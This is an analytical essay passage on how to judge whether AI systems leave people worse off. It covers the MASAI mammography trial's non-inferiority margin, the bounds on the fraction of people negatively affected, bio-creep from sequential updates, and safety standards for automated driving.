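The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial applied a non-inferiority margin to AI in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI also marked suspicious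 areas on the scans with higher scores.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. According to the trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), AI-supported screening would succeed if this rate was no more than 20% higher than in the control group. The researchers justified the margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, rather than deriving it from the benefit of a second reader.

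The result comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026). The table combines it with earlier findings by Hernström and colleagues and with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
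| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The 95% interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

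Some coverage blurred the distinction between non-inferiority and superiority. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. But the researchers said that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

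The margin allowed a 20% increase on 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, which is about 0.35 more per 1,000, or about 19 more in a group of 53,000. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, a reduction of more than 48,000. The margin therefore allowed one extra interval cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings saved. Women in the AI group had fewer interval cancers, so the trial gives no sign that the reduction in readings led to extra cancers.

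The AI also passed more narrowly than the 12% reduction suggests. If the 175 interval cancers had been split equally between the two groups, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the AI would have failed. The planners had calculated that 100,000 women would be enough, but there were so few interval cancers that the AI could pass only if its group's rate was about 11% lower than the control group's. In a trial several times larger, an AI that was truly 10% worse could have passed.

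The evidence of benefit is stronger for sensitivity, where the gain was statistically significant, and for the number of cancers found. But screening with AI found 76 more cancers and was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been discovered within two years without it. Finding them early may spare women harsher treatment later, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the types of cancer found. The additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue, did not increase.

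A second round of screening would help show which explanation is right, but the trial covered only one round. Radiologists whom Hall interviewed also pointed out that only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States. AI-supported screening might compare differently with that baseline.

### Passing while doing worse

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a result close to the "slightly worse" one described earlier. It compares Google's mammography AI with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 past mammograms in the UK's National Health Service, using a margin of 5%. The AI had higher sensitivity, at 54.1% against 43.7%. Its specificity was lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, but within the margin. With so many scans, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in specificity, so the AI counted as non-inferior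 on specificity even though it was almost certainly worse.

The gap amounts to about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, before any second reading. A margin that is small relative to the number of correct results can still allow a large proportional increase in errors. A 5% margin would have let specificity fall to about 90%, doubling the first reader's false alarms from about 48 to nearly 100 per 1,000.

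The number of people who lose out can be larger still. In the example of 10,000 cases, in which humans make 300 errors, a 20% margin allows a system up to 360. If it makes 360, between 60 and 360 of them could be negative flips.

A non-inferiority margin is therefore an odd compromise between the two standards. It applies the language of case-by-case dominance, "no worse than the baseline", to an average. On that average it is also looser than the aggregate-benefit standard, which would reject any system that made more than 300 equally serious errors. The main argument for accepting more errors is that the system brings another benefit, such as shorter waits or more time for radiologists to see patients. If that benefit outweighs the extra errors, the system can still meet the aggregate-benefit standard once the assessor counts every kind of harm. Whoever sets the margin should then name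 that benefit and check that the system delivers it, as MASAI did by counting readings.

### Small groups

An average can also hide a large loss in a small group. Suppose that 5% of the women in a screening programme have an unusual kind of breast tissue but the same interval cancer rate as everyone else. If using AI doubles their rate and changes nothing for the other 95%, the overall rate rises by only 5%. For the overall rate to rise by 20%, their rate would have to become five times as high.

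A trial the size of MASAI would be too small to rule out a large increase in interval cancers among these women. Each arm would include about 2,650 of them, who would have about five interval cancers at the control group's rate. Even if both arms had exactly five, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.3 to 3.5, so the AI could have more than tripled the rate. To bring the upper end below 1.2 with equal counts in both arms, each arm would need about 231 interval cancers. That would require about 131,000 of these women in each arm, and more than 5 million women in the whole trial.

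MASAI's results for particular groups are encouraging but limited. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. Hall reports that sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check for differences between those groups.

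The exception was in situ cancer. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a sensitivity of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it. These percentages come from only 75 cancers with AI and 49 without it, and one more missed cancer in the control group would have made sensitivity higher with AI. The difference is not evidence that AI is worse at detecting in situ cancer, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity.

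Researchers can reduce the problem by setting a separate margin for each group that matters and recruiting enough people from it. They can also choose a more common outcome. Sensitivity, for example, uses all the cancers in a group, not just the few that screening missed, although it measures harm less directly.

### Bio-creep

Repeated updates create another problem if each version is compared only with the one before. Suppose a developer updates an AI five times, and each update increases its errors by 5%. Every update is within a 10% margin, but after the fifth, the AI makes about 28% more errors than the original (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). In the example of 10,000 cases, its errors would rise from 200 to 255. After nine such updates, it would make 310 errors, more than the people it replaced.

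Researchers who study drug trials call this build-up of tolerated losses bio-creep. It is a greater risk with software, which is much easier to change than a drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compared six policies for deciding which versions to approve. A version was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them improved.

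In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated each time. Any single update looked like a fair exchange, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In a second, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, the company retrained the program as more data arrived. The table gives the program's sensitivity, and the results for specificity were similar in the first two simulations.

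| Policy | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, fluctuating proposals | Average sensitivity, retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
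| The same, but allow more tests after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each proposal with the last approved version led to bio-creep, a decline in performance over successive approvals. The company won approval for about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points. Comparing each proposal with the original version prevented this, but once the program had improved, a new version could lose most of the gains and still look acceptable.

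The last two policies avoided both problems by requiring a new version to be acceptable against every version approved so far. Each test has some chance of approving a bad version, so a company that proposes enough versions will eventually get one through. Feng and colleagues therefore had both policies limit the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 rounds of proposals, which made each test stricter. The more generous policy relaxed this limit after a version had proved better than its predecessors.

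Stricter tests delay good updates. When the company retrained on more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the strict policies took longer to reach it. These policies also depend on stable conditions. In another simulation, where the ranking of old and new versions changed often, the policy that limited bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and that updates be approved automatically in between.

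### Updates to medical devices

Leaving a medical AI unchanged also carries risk. When the NHS study moved from past mammograms to a trial deployment at 12 sites, the new scans differed enough that the AI's threshold needed recalibrating. Yet manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six of the 416 FDA-authorised AI devices examined in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

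Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining on models they had built to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained models at each of three American hospitals and then retrained them on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

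Retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. In the worst case, the AUC of a model from a Boston hospital fell from 0.878 to 0.610 on that hospital's own patients. The update would have passed a non-inferiority test run only at the new hospital. The models were simple and the retraining was not designed to preserve earlier performance, so a careful manufacturer could probably do better. It could also keep a separate version for each hospital.

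The FDA originally authorised a fixed model and required a new submission for most changes. It now also accepts a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its original application. According to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols*, the plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will check that the device remains safe and effective. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

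When the FDA set out these aims, it had discussed the plans only at a high level. It began a research project with Feng and others on how to test frequent updates. The project includes work on updates that protect against declining performance and on how to reuse a single set of test cases, since collecting new cases for every minor change may be impractical.

The choice of comparator matters as much as the size of the margin. Comparing each update only with its predecessor would repeat the policy that led to bio-creep in the simulations. A safer plan would require each update to stay within the margin of the original and of every later approved version, at every hospital that uses the device.

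## Can a trial show who was made worse off?

A trial usually can't show who was made worse off. A randomised trial shows how often harm occurs under each system, but case-by-case dominance compares each person's outcomes under both systems, and each person experiences only one. The other outcome is counterfactual, meaning it would have happened if the person had been in the other group. Researchers can still calculate the smallest and largest share of people who could be worse off. They can narrow that range with information about individuals or extra assumptions, but it often stays wide for rare harms.

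If a woman in MASAI's AI-supported group later had an interval cancer, nobody can rerun her screening to find out whether two radiologists would have caught it. ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem by having radiologists and an AI read the same scans. Developers of driverless cars face the same problem after a crash, and try to get around it by simulating a human driver in the same situation.

Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their harm rates is a fair estimate of the average effect. But many mixtures of gains and losses can produce the same difference. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes an online experiment in which half of the users shown each version of a product click on something. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have put off every user who would otherwise have clicked and won over every user who would not.

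### The fraction negatively affected

The fraction negatively affected (FNA) is the share of people whose outcome is worse under the new system than it would have been under the baseline. For a yes-or-no harm, each person falls into one of four groups: harmed under both the new system and the baseline, harmed under neither, harmed only under the new system, or harmed only under the baseline.

| | Harm under the baseline | No harm under the baseline |
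|---|---|---|
| Harm under the new system | Harm either way | Worse off |
| No harm under the new system | Better off | No harm either way |

A trial shows only two totals. The harm rate under the new system, p1, is the sum of the top row, and the harm rate under the baseline, p0, is the sum of the left column. It follows that

FNA = p1 − share who suffer harm either way.

The FNA is smallest when the two systems harm the same people as far as possible, which leaves only the excess of p1 over p0, if there is one. It is largest when they harm different people as far as possible. Even then it can't exceed p1, or the share who would have been fine under the baseline, 1 − p0. The bounds are therefore

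max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ FNA ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers per 1,000 women was 1.55 with AI support (p1) and 1.76 with two radiologists (p0). Anywhere from none to all of the 82 women in the AI-supported group who had interval cancers might have avoided them with two radiologists, so the share made worse off could be anything from 0 to 1.55 per 1,000. The share made better off is 0.21 per 1,000 higher than the share made worse off, so it lies between 0.21 and 1.76. These ranges treat the measured rates as exact, and allowing for chance variation in the trial would widen them.

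The 1 − p0 limit matters when harm is common. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients had severe adverse events on chemotherapy plus the drug pembrolizumab, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. So at least 1.4% of patients fare worse on this measure with the drug, and at most 34.2% do, because only that many would have avoided a severe event on the placebo.

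Kallus proves that even a trial with unlimited data can't determine the exact fraction negatively affected (FNA), except when people with the same measured characteristics all have the same outcome under at least one of the two systems.

### Narrowing the range with information about individuals

Kallus tightens the bounds by calculating them separately for people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age or work history, and then averaging. In the worked example from the first section, the totals alone are consistent with 0 to 200 people being worse off. Calculating the bounds separately for the group of 1,000, where errors rise by 20, narrows the range to between 20 and 200.

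The upper bound falls only if the characteristics predict outcomes well enough. In a simulation, Kallus made them steadily more predictive, and the range shrank from 0–50% to a single value, 25%.

Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who find work within six months. When the calculation left out personal characteristics, the lower bound on the FNA was zero. When it included them, the lower bound was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change must leave some people worse off. The characteristics were not very informative, and the range of possible FNA values stayed wide.

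The method can't identify the individuals who lose. Kallus suggests looking first at groups for which the average effect is negative, since the lower bound comes entirely from them. If a policymaker gives each group whichever option is better for it on average, the lower bound returns to zero. Some people may still lose, but the data can no longer prove that anyone does.

### Narrowing it with assumptions

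Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, add an assumption about how closely a person's two possible outcomes go together. They measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is zero if the outcomes are unrelated and higher if the same people tend to suffer harm under both systems. In terms of harm rates, their formula is

FNA = p1(1 − p0) − ρ√[p1(1 − p1) × p0(1 − p0)].

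The table applies it to MASAI's rates.

| Assumed correlation | Worse off, per 1,000 women | Better off, per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0 to 1.55 | 0.21 to 1.76 |
| 0 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 0.94 (the highest possible) | 0 | 0.21 |

Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption in medicine that the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes is at least zero, because the patient's underlying health affects both. When a harm is common, this assumption narrows the range of estimates considerably. They examined records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter passed into the artery leading to the lungs. The procedure appeared to raise deaths within 30 days by 5.5 percentage points. The share of patients who died because of it could be anywhere from 7.4% to 29.0%, and assuming a correlation of at least zero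 lowered the upper figure to 20.7%. Because doctors chose who got the catheter, these results also depend on the records containing every relevant difference between the patients.

For a rare harm such as interval cancer, the same assumption barely lowers the upper bound on how many people were made worse off. If having an interval cancer under AI-supported screening were unrelated to having one under standard screening, almost no one would have one under both, so nearly everyone with an interval cancer under AI-supported screening would still count as worse off. A useful upper bound requires a strong correlation between the two outcomes. That is plausible because some tumours are hard for any reader to see, but MASAI can't show how strong the correlation is.

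In ScreenTrustCAD, the eight detections lost by replacing one radiologist with an AI come to about 0.14 per 1,000 women. This is only a rough guide to MASAI, because ScreenTrustCAD counted cancers found at screening and used the AI differently, but it suggests that the true number is nearer the bottom of the range than the top. For a task that both systems can do on the same case, a study with paired readings is therefore better than a randomised trial for counting who was made worse off.

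### Harm in a group that gains on average

The same positive average can result from very different effects on individuals. Wu and colleagues imagine a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%. In a second group, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average gain is 60 percentage points in both groups, although the drug kills people only in the first.

A treatment that helps on average must still harm some patients if the correlation between their outcomes with and without it is too low. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 25% to 50%. If the correlation between survival with and without treatment is below about 0.58, some patients must die because of the treatment. If the correlation is zero, the treatment kills 12.5% of patients and saves 37.5%. The smaller the average benefit, the closer the correlation has to be to 1 for nobody to be made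 worse off. In MASAI it would have to be about 0.94, its highest possible value, so AI-supported screening very probably fails case-by-case dominance even if its average benefit is real, though it is still unknown how many women are made worse off.

Wu and colleagues use the real example of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis that the FDA approved in 2001. In its main trial, deaths within 28 days fell from 31% to 25%, while serious bleeding rose by 1.5 percentage points. Based on the death rates alone, the drug could have killed anywhere from none to 25% of patients. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after further evidence failed to show a survival benefit. The case supports caution about early approvals, but the withdrawal was based on the drug's average effect, not on an estimate of the FNA.

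Gains and losses can also cancel out within one person. Yan, Frauen and colleagues separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, such as toxicity. In their example, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, but each person's loss is offset by a gain from the other effect, so nobody ends up worse off. Knowing what fraction of people each pathway harms could help a developer decide what to fix, but here too, even a randomised trial can give only upper and lower bounds.

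### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Researchers disagree about whether harm that nobody can observe should affect decisions. On the counterfactual view, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better without it. On the interventionist view, it harms a patient if it lowers the average outcome for people with the same known characteristics. An experiment can measure this second kind of harm.

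For a yes-or-no outcome, the two views recommend the same choice as long as a death caused counts the same as a death prevented, because deaths prevented minus deaths caused equals p0 − p1, which a trial measures. The views can diverge once harm has extra weight, as it does in the scoring rule of Richens, Beard and Thompson whenever λ is above zero. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, discuss a proposal by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who defend this extra weight with the maxim "first, do no harm". Under the proposal, giving a treatment that kills (an error of commission) is worse than withholding one that would have saved the patient (an error of omission).

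*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) retells the best-known example on the counterfactual side, which comes from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. A drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It saves 28% of the women and kills none, while it saves 49% of the men and kills 21%. Many people would hesitate to treat the men in the same way as the women, even though the average effect is identical.

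Sarvet and Stensrud reply that, in general, more people will die under the counterfactual rule. In this example, if a death caused counts for more than about 2.3 deaths prevented (49 divided by 21), the rule withholds the drug from men, and 28 more of every 100 men die. They also point out that doctors may properly use a new treatment that trials have found non-inferior, even though some patients would have done better on the old one. If those doctors have taken due care, "do no harm" can't simply mean avoiding all counterfactual harm.

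The 21% figure also needs more than a trial. Mueller and Pearl obtain it by adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud show that researchers can use the same records to work out the drug's average result for patients who would not choose it, because the trial gives the average for everyone and the records give it for those who would. A doctor could then ask what a patient would have chosen and use the average effect for patients who would make the same choice, without estimating how many the drug kills.

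Mueller and Pearl objected that a rational decision-maker should not ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that both sides will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The remaining disagreement is over whether to give harm extra weight, which is an ethical choice that data can't settle.

*Counterfactual Harm*, the 2025 counter-argument, bases a different objection on three hypothetical options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active.

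| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the doctor's final choice is worse than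 the first by the same test.

The interventionist alternative gives each outcome a value and compares averages, so its rankings can't be circular. But the ranking depends on the values chosen. One set in the paper puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order. The paper also concedes that the problem doesn't arise with yes-or-no outcomes.

The circle appears because the doctor counts patients without considering how much each gains or loses, and because the baseline changes at every step, as it does in bio-creep. The scoring rule of Richens and colleagues measures the size of each loss and compares every option with the same default, so it can't produce such a circle. The example is therefore a strong argument against counting winners and losers pair by pair, but it gives little reason to avoid giving harm extra weight.

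### Policies that cap or price harm

Policy learning uses past data to find a rule for whom to treat. In 2026, several groups of researchers published policy-learning methods that accept some counterfactual harm but limit it. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, start with an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms 40% by the same amount, so a rule that maximises the average outcome would treat everyone.

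Their method instead tests, for each new person, the hypothesis that treatment would do harm, and recommends treatment only if past data provide enough evidence against it. The data don't record who was harmed, but they do rule out harm for some people. If the outcome is yes-or-no, a treated person who did well can't have been harmed by treatment, and an untreated person who did badly couldn't have been made worse off by it. With a cap of 5%, on average at most 5 of every 100 new people will receive the treatment and be worse off for it.

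The 5% is a share of everyone, not just of those treated. If the rule treats only 10 people in 100, up to half of them could be made worse off. For randomised experiments, the guarantee needs no model of how outcomes arise, but outcomes must be yes-or-no, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and new people must come from the same population as the people in the old data. Jin and Egami tried the method on an AI-powered intervention to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and tightly controlled the harm rate.

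Scauda and colleagues also cap harm, but across a whole policy change. They rank groups by average gain divided by the largest possible FNA, then switch groups in that order until the total possible harm reaches the cap. In one example, a better treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains 50 points and the second gains 40, but up to 15% of the first group could lose, compared with at most 5% of the second, so the second group switches first. By this ranking, the women in Mueller and Pearl's example would get the drug before the men if there were not enough for everyone.

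This approach needs reliable outcome rates for every group. Scauda and colleagues simulated a breast cancer trial with 987 patients and ten treatment arms. With samples the size of the real trial, they correctly identified only about half of the top-priority groups. They also warn that a cap on total harm doesn't protect every individual or subgroup.

Worst-case caps have a further drawback when harm is rare. The largest possible FNA is then p1, the new system's harm rate, however bad the baseline is. In MASAI, a cap of 1 per 1,000 would rule out a full switch to AI-supported screening, whose rate was 1.55, even though standard reading had a rate of 1.76. Avoiding this requires either characteristics that predict individual outcomes well or a defensible assumption about the correlation.

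In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a penalty for harm from the outcome of each decision. The penalty is the harm rate multiplied by a weight, β. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is the worse option in four of the eight decisions. Switching to medication for the second decision lowers the total to 29 and the number of harmful operations to two. This second policy is better if avoiding one harmful operation is worth more than half a point of outcome.

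Li and colleagues calculate the harm rate by assuming a mathematical form for the link between the two possible outcomes and a correlation that no data can confirm. They recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of correlations. With MASAI's rates, for example, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the estimated share of women made worse off by about two-thirds.

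## What do ethics codes and regulations for automated driving demand?

None of the main ethics codes and regulations for automated driving demands case-by-case dominance on the road. Their drafters accept that automated cars will have some crashes that people would have avoided. They ask instead for less harm overall than human driving, or for safety at least equal to a careful and competent human driver's. Some of the codes and regulations also protect groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, and one UN regulation uses simulated drivers to test particular types of situation.

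Two of the texts are advisory. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, drew up 20 rules. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) makes 20 recommendations from an independent expert group to the European Commission. UN Regulation 157 is binding and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted wider rules for automated driving. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two safety aims, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes principles for applying them.

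| Text | Deciding words | Level at which it demands "no worse" | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code, 2017 | "a positive balance of risks" | Total, for licensing; each person's risk, for emergency programming | Human driving |
| EU expert group, 2020 | "no category of road user" may be "more at risk of harm" | Group | Conventional driving |
| UN Regulation 157 | "preventable or unpreventable" | Type of situation | Two simulated drivers |
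| UN rules of June 2026 | "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" | Total | Competent and careful driver |
| UK draft principles, 2026 | no "disproportionate increase in risk to any group" | Total, with partial protection for groups | Careful and competent driver |

### Germany's ethics code

Under rule 2 of the German code, a government may license automated systems only if they can be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers now call this a positive risk balance. Under rule 3, risks that technology can't remove don't justify keeping automated cars off the road if the balance is "fundamentally positive". Together these rules amount to the aggregate-benefit standard. A fleet that prevented 180 injuries and caused 80 others of equal severity would satisfy them.

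The baseline is easy to meet because "human driving" includes drunk and distracted driving. A car with 10% fewer crashes than average has a positive risk balance but, on Goodall's figures, still crashes about 35% more often than a careful driver.

Rule 9 seems to conflict with this. In an unavoidable accident, it is "prohibited to offset victims against one another" or to distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition. A carmaker may not program a car to kill one bystander to save several other people. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving followed Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held in its 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others.

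The rules are compatible because rule 9 restricts what a car may be programmed to choose, while rules 2 and 3 concern how much harm results. Suppose a car hits a cyclist because its sensors missed her, and a human driver would have seen her. The crash is a negative flip, but nobody traded her life for anyone else's, so it falls under the residual risk that rule 3 allows. A car that swerves into one bystander to spare three pedestrians breaks rule 9, even though it reduces the number of victims. The ban on offsetting therefore protects individuals without being a form of case-by-case dominance.

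The Commission allowed carmakers to program cars in advance to keep the number of injuries low. It thought this defensible if the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure", since it would then have been in everyone's interest before anyone knew who would be hurt. Read literally, this condition on each person's prior risk is stricter than requiring that nobody's risk rises. Programming that cut cyclists' risk by 30% and drivers' risk by 10% would not meet it, even though both groups would be safer.

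Rule 9 also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who have no part in creating them, so a car may not sacrifice bystanders to save its occupants. The Commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people already face death and it can save only some of them.

Other rules limit what may enter the calculation. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept any amount of property damage if this prevents an injury. The Commission knew that the rule could lead to bad outcomes, for instance if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill or a crash cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because it was feasible with existing technology and would work in most cases.

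The Commission thought that introducing automated driving might become an ethical duty if it prevented enough harm, but it rejected making people use automated cars solely because they were safer overall. It also held that any killing by an automated car is a wrong, however good the overall record. It compared such a death to one caused by an airbag that inflates incorrectly. The manufacturer isn't liable if it has done everything that could reasonably be expected of it to reduce the risk.

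### The EU expert group's recommendations

The EU group's standard for total harm is slightly weaker than the German code's. Its first recommendation is that automated vehicles "decrease, or at least do not increase" physical harm compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving, so equal harm is acceptable. But under the same recommendation, no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, may face more risk than under the benchmark. Koopman and Widen's hypothetical vehicle, which kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, has a positive risk balance but fails the recommendation.

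Bonnefon and colleagues also say that other benefits, such as cleaner air or less congestion, cannot make up for physical harm. This excludes the usual argument for a non-inferiority margin, which is that other benefits justify risking a slightly worse outcome. The MASAI trial's planners, for example, tolerated a possible rise in interval cancers because AI would save radiologists' time. Under this rule, a robotaxi company could not defend 1% more injuries by pointing to shorter journeys.

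Each new model or update must also pass separately. Suppose a manufacturer sells five models that cover the same distance. Four of them reduce injuries by 30% and the fifth increases them by 20%. The fifth model fails, even though injuries across the whole fleet fall by 20%.

Each update is still compared with conventional driving, though, not with the version it replaces. This prevents bio-creep from making a car less safe than the human benchmark. But an update can lose most of the gains made so far, as in the policy Feng and colleagues simulated, where every new version had to match only the original. A car that had 50% fewer injuries than the benchmark could fall back to 5% fewer and still pass. The expert group wanted safety to improve continuously but proposed no test of whether it had.

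The group acknowledged that its recommendation would be hard to check, because deaths and injuries are rare, police records miss many crashes, and conclusive statistics may take decades. It therefore also wanted data on near-collisions and on particular functions, such as how reliably a car recognises traffic lights. Like Koopman and Widen, it warned against comparing new cars in good weather with older cars in all weathers.

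Under a separate recommendation, carmakers should go beyond "no worse" and reduce existing inequalities. The measure is a group's share of harm divided by its share of time on the road. If cyclists account for 5% of the time and 15% of serious injuries, their ratio is 3. If automated cars then halved everyone else's serious injuries and left the number of injured cyclists unchanged, no group would be worse off, so the cars would satisfy the first recommendation. But cyclists would now suffer about 26% of the serious injuries, and their ratio would rise to about 5. Regulators could require cars to drive more cautiously around cyclists. The recommendations leave it to further research and public debate whether people would accept such differences in treatment.

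The EU group approached emergencies in the same way. It preferred to treat a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash as the result of how the car distributes risk all the time, whereas the German Commission concentrated on which choices to forbid. For example, a car that gives cyclists more room throughout a journey has already affected who is likely to be hurt if something goes wrong.

### UN Regulation 157 and its simulated drivers

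UN Regulation 157 governs Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways. The regulation uses two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver to judge three kinds of situation (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024, *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*). In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane close ahead. In a cut-out, the vehicle in front leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third, the vehicle in front brakes unexpectedly.

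An assessor simulates an event with a model driver at the wheel. If the model avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. Otherwise, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the system is not expected to do better. The regulation provides the models as guidance for deciding which crashes are preventable.

One of the models reacts at fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, it works as follows.

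| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car leaves its "wandering zone" | More than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| The model perceives the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| It begins to brake | A further 0.75 seconds |
| Condition for braking | Less than 2 seconds to a collision at current speeds |
| Full braking | 7.6 metres per second squared, reached in 0.6 seconds |

Suppose this model driver is approaching a slower car at a relative speed of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, when the slower car starts to move across. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes, and by about 9.5 metres more before the speeds match. If the gap was 30 metres when the other car left its wandering zone, the driver avoids a crash, so an automated system that crashed would fail. If the gap was 15 metres, the driver crashes too, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

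The alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, has no such sharp thresholds. It predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and up to 6 if a collision is imminent. A crash can therefore count as preventable under one model but not the other.

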